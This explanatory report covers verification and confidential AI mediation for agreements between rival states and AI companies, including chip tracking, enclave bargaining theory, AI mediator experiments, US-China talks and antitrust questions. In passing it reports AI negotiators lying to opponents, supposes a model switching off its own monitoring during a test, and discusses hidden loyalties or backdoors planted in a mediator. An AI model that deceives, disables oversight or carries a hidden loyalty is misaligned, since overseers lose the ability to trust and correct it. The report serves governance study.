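Sales records can narrow the search. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has about 20.2 million leading AI chips, and researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

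New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, A's hidden stock would stop growing and gradually become outdated. The hardest part would be finding the chips that A already owned when the agreement began.

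A confidential model could help a little with this search. Baker and colleagues note that the technology that protects records of computing can also protect declarations of who owns the chips. An AI inspector in the isolated room might compare A's purchase records with a manufacturer's sales records without showing either to B. This would catch a careless omission, but not chips that A had bought through smugglers who kept false records or none.

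*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult, which makes the seabed a less attractive hiding place. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would suffer about 47 interruptions a day, and many such faults require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part.

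Satellites would probably not detect the heat from an underwater site once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Building it would be much easier to notice, because it would need large pressure vessels from one of a few shipyards and cables laid by one of about 60 specialised ships, which normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues think an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, is more likely.

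The people who build and run a hidden site are another source of evidence, but a smaller site needs fewer of them. A tip from one employee might be enough for B to ask to visit a particular building. The inspectors only have to find out whether the building contains AI chips, so the visit need not expose A's models or data. If A refuses, B can count the refusal against A, as inspectors do under the nuclear non-proliferation rules.

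## Negotiating and exchanging safety information through a confidential model

Checks on data centres are useful only if States A and B have an agreement to comply with. They may fail to reach one that would benefit both, partly because a negotiator who reveals the least they would accept will probably get no more than that. A confidential model could be given both sides' real positions and release only the terms of a deal. How much this would help depends on why rivals fail to agree.

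### Why rivals miss deals they would both prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 70 from a war and B 10, so any settlement that gives A between 70 and 90, and B the rest, is better for both than war.

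Fearon found two main reasons why rational states miss such settlements. The first is private information. Each state knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and it can get better terms by exaggerating them. Talking doesn't solve this, because a weak state can make the same claims as a strong one. The second is the commitment problem, which the political scientist Robert Powell later developed. A state may turn down good terms because the other side would have a reason to break them later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence and considers the second more dangerous. A state on the verge of a decisive lead can promise to share the benefits, but once it has the lead, nobody can hold it to that promise.

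A confidential model could reduce the first problem where evidence exists. For example, it could read the test results of A's newest model and give B an agreed one-line summary, so B would not have to take A's word. It could not verify A's willingness to fight or to put up with a long pause in AI development, because no file reliably records that willingness. It also does not reduce the commitment problem, because it has no power over what either state does after the talks.

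Trade in ideas has a further difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. A company with a new way of detecting deception in AI models might be willing to sell it to a rival, but it can't prove that the method works without revealing it. A confidential model is much better suited than a human buyer to inspecting the method, because its record of what it inspected can be deleted afterwards.

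### Letting a buyer's agent see the idea

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an economic model. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI. The seller and the buyer each send an AI agent into an enclave, and the buyer sets a maximum budget for its agent. The seller's agent reveals the whole idea, the buyer's agent judges its value, and the two agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

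Let ω be the value of the idea with the buyer's investment, and α the fraction of that value the seller could earn alone. Without an enclave, the buyer could take any idea it saw, so the seller reveals nothing and earns αω. With one, the agents split the gain from working together equally, which gives a price of

P = ω(1 + α) / 2

If the idea is worth $100 million and the seller could earn $40 million alone, the price is $70 million, and the buyer and seller each gain $30 million from the sale. According to the main theorem, if the enclave is secure enough and each agent faithfully serves its owner, the only equilibrium is full disclosure followed by a sale.

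The arrangement can tolerate some mistakes by the agents. The seller's agent refuses offers that are too low, and the budget limits any overpayment. In one example, where ideas are worth between 0 and 1, the buyer still profits on average with pricing errors of up to 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget.

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the buyer's agent should see the whole idea instead of cryptographic proofs of a few facts about it. Those facts might also be true of something the buyer doesn't want. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift could end up with an elephant if he only asks for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel.

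### When the enclave might leak

To allow for imperfect security, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that thieves need the shares held by k of them. Each provider that breaks into its own enclave has a probability p of getting caught. The theft pays only if nobody notices any of the k break-ins, and each thief then gets ω/k. Otherwise each pays a penalty C. The secret is safe as long as its value does not exceed

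Φ = kC (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three providers, a $10 million penalty and a 50 per cent chance of catching each break-in, the enclaves can protect an idea worth up to $210 million. At a 1 per cent chance of detection, the limit falls to about $0.9 million. Rival states are closer to the second case, because the physical attacks of 2025 let a machine's owner steal secrets with little risk of discovery. A state that owned the machines might also not fear the penalty.

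When an idea is worth more than Φ, the seller reveals only a part worth Φ, and both sides still do better than with no deal. This assumes the idea can be divided. A company could sell one of several safety tests this way, but half of a training method may be useless.

The agents also have to behave as though the enclave is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play the seller's agent and scored how much of an invention each one revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told there was no enclave and 0.45 when they were told there was one. A successful attestation raised it only to 0.47, and three models revealed less than before. A failed attestation cut it to 0.09. The models therefore reacted well to a warning, but a dishonest host could get almost as much from them with a false claim as with real proof. A's engineers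 would do better to check the attestation themselves before giving their agent any secrets.

The enclave in this experiment was imaginary. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let AI players in the board game Diplomacy negotiate under the same rules of secrecy. The players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances.

### A private mediator and the incentive to lie

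The theorem about selling ideas assumes that the agents can see everything that affects the price. Once the idea is in the enclave, both agents know its value. In most negotiations, however, each side knows only its own valuation.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information causes an unavoidable loss in bargaining. They considered a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them and cannot be certain that a deal would benefit both. No procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does while also making honesty each side's best strategy, keeping participation voluntary, and requiring no money from outsiders.

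Suppose A owns a safety method and would lose some of its lead by giving it to B. The loss to A and the gain to B could each be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each side privately enters its number into a perfectly secure model. If B's number is higher, the model outputs a sale at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise it outputs "no deal" and deletes both numbers.

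A's true loss is 40. If both sides are honest, they have a 60 per cent chance of a deal, which brings A an average profit of 15, so A's expected profit is 9. If A says 60 while B stays honest, the chance of a deal falls to 40 per cent, but the average profit from a deal doubles to 30 and A's expected profit rises to 12. A therefore does better by lying, even though nobody will ever see its number.

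B has the same reason to understate its gain. When each side responds optimally to the other's lying, they reach a deal only if B's gain exceeds A's loss by at least 25. If the true numbers are 40 and 60, A says about 52, B says about 48, and they lose a deal worth 20. Overall, they agree 28 per cent of the time instead of 50. They lose only about 16 per cent of the possible benefit, because the deals they miss are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better in this case.

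An outsider could make honesty the best strategy by charging B the number A gave and paying A the number B gave. The outsider would have to cover the difference, which averages 33 per deal, and A and B could agree to lie at his expense. A model that read each side's internal files might detect some lies, but officials who knew this would write their files with the model in mind.

Negotiating over several issues at once can help. *Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, 2025) proves that mediation can be honest, efficient and voluntary if the parties' preferences meet a "quid pro quo" condition, roughly that each would give way on one issue to get its way on the other. However, *Experimental investigation of ODR systems* (Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt, 2026) notes that with two issues this works only in a limited range of cases. A and B might still do better by negotiating inspections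 and the length of a pause together than separately.

### When secrecy does help a mediator

A mediator with no money, power or inside knowledge can still prevent some wars, at least in theory. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) explains how, drawing on work by Myerson and by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani.

Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 100, and war would destroy 30 of it. Each party is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong party would take the remaining 70 from a weak one, while two equally matched parties would get 35 each. A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent therefore expects 52.5 from a war, so it refuses an equal split, which would give it only 50.

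The mediator privately asks both parties how strong they are. It can then propose equal splits more often when both are strong, so a strong party that receives such a proposal can infer that its opponent is probably strong too. If that probability is above about 57 per cent, the party expects less from war than the 50 it would get from the split, so it accepts. This works only because the mediator never reveals what the opponent said.

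A weak party could still claim to be strong in the hope of a larger share. To discourage this, the mediator must sometimes refuse to help a party that says it is strong, even though refusal means war. An enclave helps here because a program whose code both sides have read would carry out the refusal, whereas a human mediator might back down.

Casella and colleagues tested the theory on people, using a computer mediator that everyone knew would follow the best possible rule. The players were more honest with the computer than with each other, and more willing to admit weakness. But peace was no more common than when they talked directly. Even a little dishonesty makes it rational to reject some of the mediator's proposals, and the players rejected enough of them to cancel the benefit.

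Casella and colleagues also cite Fey and Ramsay's finding that such a mediator offers no advantage when a party's secret is how much war would hurt it. A private mediator may therefore help with uncertainty about how strong A's AI is, but not about how much a pause would hurt A.

### Experiments with AI mediators and delegates

People have negotiated through AI in several experiments, but none involved states or real secrets. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt, and GPT-4o played the angry buyer. GPT-5 mediated some of the disputes, untrained people mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

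The talks broke down 47 per cent of the time with the AI mediator, 58 per cent with the human and 54 per cent with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI's messages calmed the sellers, whose negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, it seemed to help them find more valuable deals, though the evidence was borderline. Both kinds of mediator knew what each side wanted, so the experiment did not test whether people would tell an AI the truth.

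*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) studied the stage before the talks, when a mediator prepares each side separately. Trust in the mediator rose by an average of 0.67 points among the 20 people who used an AI and 0.64 points among the 18 who had a human. The AI was better at working out what people wanted.

An AI can also negotiate for one side. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. They could use an adviser that suggested moves, an AI that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted for them. Only groups with the delegate seemed to do better than groups without AI, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. People often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and so lost the benefit, but 44 per cent preferred the adviser and 19 per cent the delegate. Governments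 would probably also insist on approving each move, and might lose much of the benefit in the same way.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) matched GPT-5 against students at the end of a business-school negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the gains when they negotiated only over price. With seven issues, the students did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. When models negotiated with one another, the lie rate was about 11 per cent for Grok-4 and 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23 per cent in talks over several issues and 50 per cent in talks over price alone. An enclave that deletes the conversation would also delete the evidence of such lies, so A and B might want it to check factual claims against their files before the deletion.

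A state may not notice that its delegate is a worse negotiator than its rival's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, the company's best model at the time represented some people and its smallest model represented others. The better model earned $2.68 more per item sold and paid $2.45 less per item bought, when the median price was $12. People rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them. A state with weaker models would therefore be wise to insist on a single agreed mediator, or on the same model for both delegates.

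### Comparing incidents, findings and safety methods

Incident reports are probably the best place to start, because both sides can gain without giving up much. Suppose two AI companies have each seen a model switch off its own monitoring during a test. Neither wants to describe the accident to the other. A confidential model could read both reports and answer "same", "related" or "different", which reveals at most 1.6 bits. A fixed program would do this poorly, because the companies might describe the same fault in different words. If the answer was "same", they could decide whether to exchange details.

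One company could abuse the system by inventing incidents to find out which ones the other had experienced. Fifty invented reports could reveal up to 79 bits of information. To prevent this, the companies could limit the number of comparisons and require each report to include the original test logs, which are harder to fake than a description.

Findings about dangerous capabilities are more sensitive. Suppose the companies want to know whether both have seen a model give real help with a biological weapon, and the enclave outputs yes only if both report that they have. Only a company that reports yes learns the other's answer, so a company that has not seen such help could lie to find out whether the other has. The enclave would therefore have to check the evidence before counting a yes. With ten companies, it could reveal only whether at least three had seen the problem, which would make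 it much harder to tell which ones.

Even a correct answer may reveal too much. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, just learning that the Manhattan Project had achieved a nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Confirming that a model can do something dangerous might encourage a competitor to build a model with the same capability.

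Safety methods fit the NDAI design most closely. Two companies could each put a method into an enclave, which would test both on an open model and release both or neither. Each company's agent could also check that company's research files, so that the company would not trade for a method it already had. But a company that would benefit from its rival using a method can simply publish it. The enclave is for methods that also give their owner a commercial or military advantage, and two of similar value may not be easy to find.

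### Finding a pause that both would accept

In Forethought's sketches of coordination technology, AI delegates in a larger negotiation would talk through a neutral mediation system and return to the people they represent with a proposal or when they needed a decision. Forethought suggests practising on low-stakes disputes first, since these need less security. One reader warned that if every such system ran on the same model, they would all share its weaknesses and biases.

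The simplest question to settle about a joint pause in training large models is how long it should last. The mediator could ask A and B for their preferred lengths, then propose the shorter one. If A says six months and B says three, the pause lasts three months, as B wants. A would prefer a longer pause but can't get one by exaggerating, and giving a lower number could only make the result worse for A. Both can therefore answer honestly. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because nobody is bargaining over a payment.

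Real negotiations would rarely be this simple. If A were ahead, it might demand compensation for pausing, and both sides would again have a reason to exaggerate. They would also attach conditions, such as an exemption for safety research. A language model could be very useful for detecting when the two sides meant different things by "safety research" and suggesting a definition that suited both.

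Even a failed negotiation would reveal some information. If A had offered terms and the model returned "no deal", A would know that B had refused them. With several parties, none would know which of the others had refused. Repeated attempts could help them narrow down who it was, so the parties would have to agree on a limit.

The greatest weakness is that an enclave can't make either side keep a promise to pause training. It can hold a payment or a file until both sides have delivered, but either side could resume training the day after agreeing to pause. A and B could reduce the risk by agreeing to pause for one month at a time and renewing only if the checks on their data centres found nothing wrong. Each would then risk little more than a month's progress, as long as the checks could detect a violation that quickly.

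### Cartels and coups

Forethought warns that people could use confidential coordination for price-fixing, crime rings and even coups. The features that help honest negotiators are just as useful to conspirators. An officer who wants to overthrow a government takes a great risk each time he asks a colleague to join. An enclave could collect every officer's answer in secret and reveal the names only if enough had said yes. Companies could fix prices through a mediator that deletes the discussion, leaving investigators no emails to find. A joint pause could also look like a cartel's agreement to restrict output, which is one reason antitrust law matters to AI companies.

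A public service for AI safety talks could limit the danger by publishing its program, accepting only certain subjects, and recording who took part and when. Conspirators could still set up their own enclave, because anyone can rent the hardware. Forethought hopes that better coordination would also help the rest of society resist such groups. But small groups with a clear common interest already organise more easily than the public, so they may benefit first. Forethought expects that speeding up some versions of the technology would do more good than harm, but considers the question open.

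### AI as an enforcer of treaties

A more ambitious proposal addresses the commitment problem by having AI enforce treaties between great powers. People within a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them, but rival powers have never had an institution they trusted enough to punish them for breaking treaties. Advocates suggest that an AI system with control of weapons could follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee.

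They expect the rivals' own AI systems to work out the details. These systems might inspect each other's weights, train a successor together, or keep its weights in joint custody. The checks would be good enough as long as both sides preferred the remaining risk to war. Political leaders might accept the arrangement because they would already depend on AI to run their armed forces. Even rivals with completely opposed aims should prefer a lottery, with odds that reflected their strength, to a war that destroyed part of the prize. Larger agreements would follow once small ones had worked.

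One critic replies that rising stakes could have the opposite effect. If losing the race means losing everything, a state may attack before any agreement is ready. The advocates would have to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger of one side taking control. They accept that rapid change makes promises harder to trust, but think it also puts more pressure on states to negotiate. Another, more hopeful reader expects such deals to weaken the competitive pressures that many people fear will shape a future with advanced AI.

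The proposal requires much more trust than a confidential mediator does. If A planted a hidden loyalty in the mediator, B would get a false verdict and might discover it later, but if the loyalty were in the enforcer, B would already have handed over its weapons. Even an enforcer that worked perfectly could be dangerous, because its rules would favour whoever was powerful when the parties wrote them. The proposal's advocates warn that if the AI systems served political leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could permanently divide the world among themselves.

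## Whether rival governments and firms would take part

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to tell each other about accidents, but they have not announced any way to check on each other. Some leading American companies have gone further and promised to allow audits, but only by auditors they hire themselves.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow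 Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House now calls AI "super intelligence".

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

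Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, mentions a similar but narrower promise from November 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

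Neither government backed joint verification or shared computing in any of these announcements. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen, quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing only wanted to keep the talks going.

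The incident channel could provide the first official use for a confidential model. Researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents from one country getting into the other's infrastructure by accident, much as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal. He says it is unclear how either government could then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A confidential model could read the agents' instructions and logs and report whether they contained an order to attack. That would be useful but not conclusive, because the order might be somewhere else. The two governments would have to agree on the machines, the model and the questions before any incident, and record hashes of the logs as the agents worked. They have not yet said publicly what counts as an incident.

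### Which research rivals could share

American and Chinese scientists work together much more than their governments do. Researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers.

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of safety research rivals could share at acceptable risk. They assess four areas of research for four dangers: the work might advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

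| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Reveals details of hardware, or lets a partner plant a flaw that fakes compliance | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to suit its own companies | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner misuses the cluster or tampers with it | Harder to share |
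| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also improve a rival's models | Harder to share |

Verification is relatively safe to cooperate on because it mostly confirms claims that one side has already made, and the two sides can agree in advance on how much a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let one another fly surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against planted flaws by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find bugs. Protocols look safer still, since they mainly consist of things both sides already know.

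Work on a confidential model would fall into both the easier and the harder areas. Rivals could study the tools together at fairly low risk, but using them to inspect a model for dangerous abilities would require shared computers and sensitive tests. Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by risk, without weighing benefits, and the ranking is their own judgement of what governments ought to find acceptable.

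### What the companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord commits them to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. By the end of that month, each company is now due to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The White House said the controls should keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways" (Reuters, *US administration officials met with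 signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These audits may reassure the public more than they reassure competitors, who would have to trust an auditor that the audited company chose and paid. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). An auditor with that access could be thorough but would learn a lot that could help a rival if he later worked for one. Harack thinks confidential computing could safely give auditors access to training data, algorithms and weights, whereas today they can usually only query a model from outside. The accord could therefore create the first regular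 demand for confidential audits, even though it doesn't require them.

Under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a 2024 summit in Seoul, 13 developers that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so. Only companies signed, but Bucknall and colleagues think governments could set the criteria for judging the frameworks and make sure the companies keep their word. Chinese developers have their own voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round.

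### Antitrust law and the case for a waiver

On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that makes the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

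Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies do not need to wait for one. The best argument for a waiver is in a statement signed in July by senior staff at several laboratories, who described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. If they are right, permission to slow down individually is worth little. The plaintiffs' lawyer warns against leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that a competitive market leaves room for responsibility and genuine progress.

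A waiver for American companies might also make agreement with China harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Amodei's essay called for slowing China's progress too, and that the state newspaper China Daily responded that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

A confidential intermediary would reduce the antitrust risk when rival companies share information. If they used it only to compare incident reports, none would see another's prices, customers or launch dates, which competitors could use to coordinate their business.

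Using a confidential AI system would not make an agreement to slow down any more lawful. Antitrust law is concerned with what competitors agree and how it affects the market, however they reach the agreement. A model that read four companies' plans and proposed the same six-month pause to all of them would be doing the work of a cartel's organiser. Even a model that only checked compliance could make the antitrust problem worse, because cartels tend to break down when members cheat in secret, and reliable verification would prevent that.

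Deleting the discussion also creates a legal risk, because companies in a lawsuit have to preserve relevant evidence. It would leave an honest company with no record to show that the talks had stayed on safety.

The companies would face less legal risk if a government set the rule, the model checked whether each company complied, and each company decided separately what to do next. Keeping an encrypted log that only a court or regulator could open would also help them defend themselves, but it would create another set of secrets that someone could steal.

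### Does better verification produce agreements?

Being able to check more without exposing secrets may not lead rivals to agree to more, though supporters of confidential AI often assume it would. American inspectors worked at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk under a 1987 treaty mainly because what the two governments would accept had changed. Washington already had the means to post people at a factory gate in 1963, when the two sides could not settle on three or seven inspections a year.

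Daley argues that the numbers of inspections proposed in 1963 were political. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no scientist had calculated that three or seven inspections would be enough. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could hide a test by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and people tended to choose the assumptions that suited their side. Daley, who draws here on the historian Nancy Gallagher, expects the same in AI, where opponents could treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement can't be verified.

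Researchers at Uppsala University have recorded 99 inspection arrangements in arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. One team using the data counts 33 treaties and another counts 31. The data can't show directly whether technology produces agreements, because they cover only concluded treaties and leave out talks that failed for lack of a good method. But they do show that some practices changed little while satellites and sensors improved enormously. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find that states inspected each other directly in 58 of the 61 arrangements between two countries, and that direct inspection was the most common form throughout the period. In treaties with more members, states inspected each other directly in only 53 per cent of arrangements, and international bodies handled the rest. The number of countries involved predicted the type of inspector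 better than anything else.

A deal between the United States and China would probably have them inspect each other. Designs in which each side relies on its own computers would suit such a deal better than designs that depend on a new international agency.

The reply to the sceptics is that leaders seldom seek a limit that their advisers say nobody could check. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American and Soviet scientists also tested ways to verify nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, before their governments had settled terms, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control talks progress.

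Both views can be right, depending on what keeps a state from agreeing. Suppose a limit on training runs would be worth 30 to the leading state, in arbitrary units, mainly because there would be fewer accidents. If human inspectors would expose secrets worth 40, the state would refuse. If a confidential model cut that loss to 10, the state would gain 20 by agreeing. But if the limit also meant giving up a lead worth 50, the state would refuse even if the model exposed no secrets. Daley similarly argues that a state expecting a lasting and decisive advantage has little reason to join even an agreement that only warns each side of the other's large training runs.

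Better tools can narrow the range of terms that rivals would accept. A series of harmless-looking attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them and analyse them later with a stronger AI. A cautious government would count that risk against signing.

### What rivals could do instead

Human inspectors are available now, and rivals have accepted them before, at the factory gate in Votkinsk. Their job would be harder inside an AI company, because they would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous rather than whether a truck is carrying a banned missile. The rules would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The agency that applies those rules limits its inspectors to seven years' service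 and loses expertise as a result. A confidential model would avoid that turnover, but both sides would have to vet every new version.

Findings from a neutral institution can be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This may be why treaties in the Uppsala data gave such institutions 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating, but only 21 per cent of all arrangements. States rarely demand a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

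One proposal is for a new global organisation to do this. Chennery and colleagues would instead start with governments overseeing AI laboratories, while preparing for an international inspectorate. Their slower plan seems more realistic, since the United States and China are still working out an incident hotline.

Spying needs no agreement, though an agreement can make it easier. Ten clauses in the Uppsala data forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two countries. The United States and China could make the same promises about data centres and their power supplies without buying any new equipment. Satellites can find a data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't show what the models inside can do.

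The easiest way to share much safety knowledge is to publish it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in an interim scientific report on AI safety in May 2024. Governments have occasionally shared even nuclear safety knowledge directly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon. Confidential AI is worth the effort only for material that neither side can publish or safely show to an inspector, such as a model's weights or the questions in a biological weapons test.

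### Pilots, and who would pay for them

Daley wants scientists, laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to test possible systems before negotiators commit themselves. They could begin with unofficial exercises, or with separate ones in each country. Each round of tests would measure what a system detects, how quickly it gives warning, and how much it leaks when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. The teams trying to defeat the system would agree on their assumptions beforehand and disclose their funders, and others would repeat their work. A panel that both sides trusted would handle any results that amounted to instructions for cheating and publish only its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. The test ban took two decades, which Daley thinks is too long for AI, so the rounds would have to be short.

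Western and Chinese scientists at an unofficial meeting in Venice have already identified verification as a subject for joint work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared research cluster could be used to test verifiable computing.

The easiest trials would involve parties that are already subject to the same courts. A company and its own government's safety institute could repeat OpenMined's test, this time with a model and questions that are really secret. Two companies in one country could then compare reports of old incidents that no longer matter commercially. Rival states could start with a public model and invented secrets, and invite each other's experts to try to steal them. If the experts succeeded, neither state would lose anything, and both would learn what to fix before risking real weights.

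Most of the builders so far are nonprofits, universities and companies, including OpenMined and Google. British public bodies have also taken part. The country's safety institute joined OpenMined's trial, and Rowstron built his auditor at a government research funder. Much of the design work on verification comes from MIRI, RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Uppsala findings came from a two-day event with about 60 participants.

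Harack expects commercial demand to help pay for the technology. Customers would like to know which model they are using and whether it keeps their data, and a company could use one set of tools to prove that it follows several sets of rules. This demand should improve the protection available to businesses, but few customers need a computer that can withstand a direct attack by the American or Chinese state, so governments would probably have to pay for that level of security themselves.
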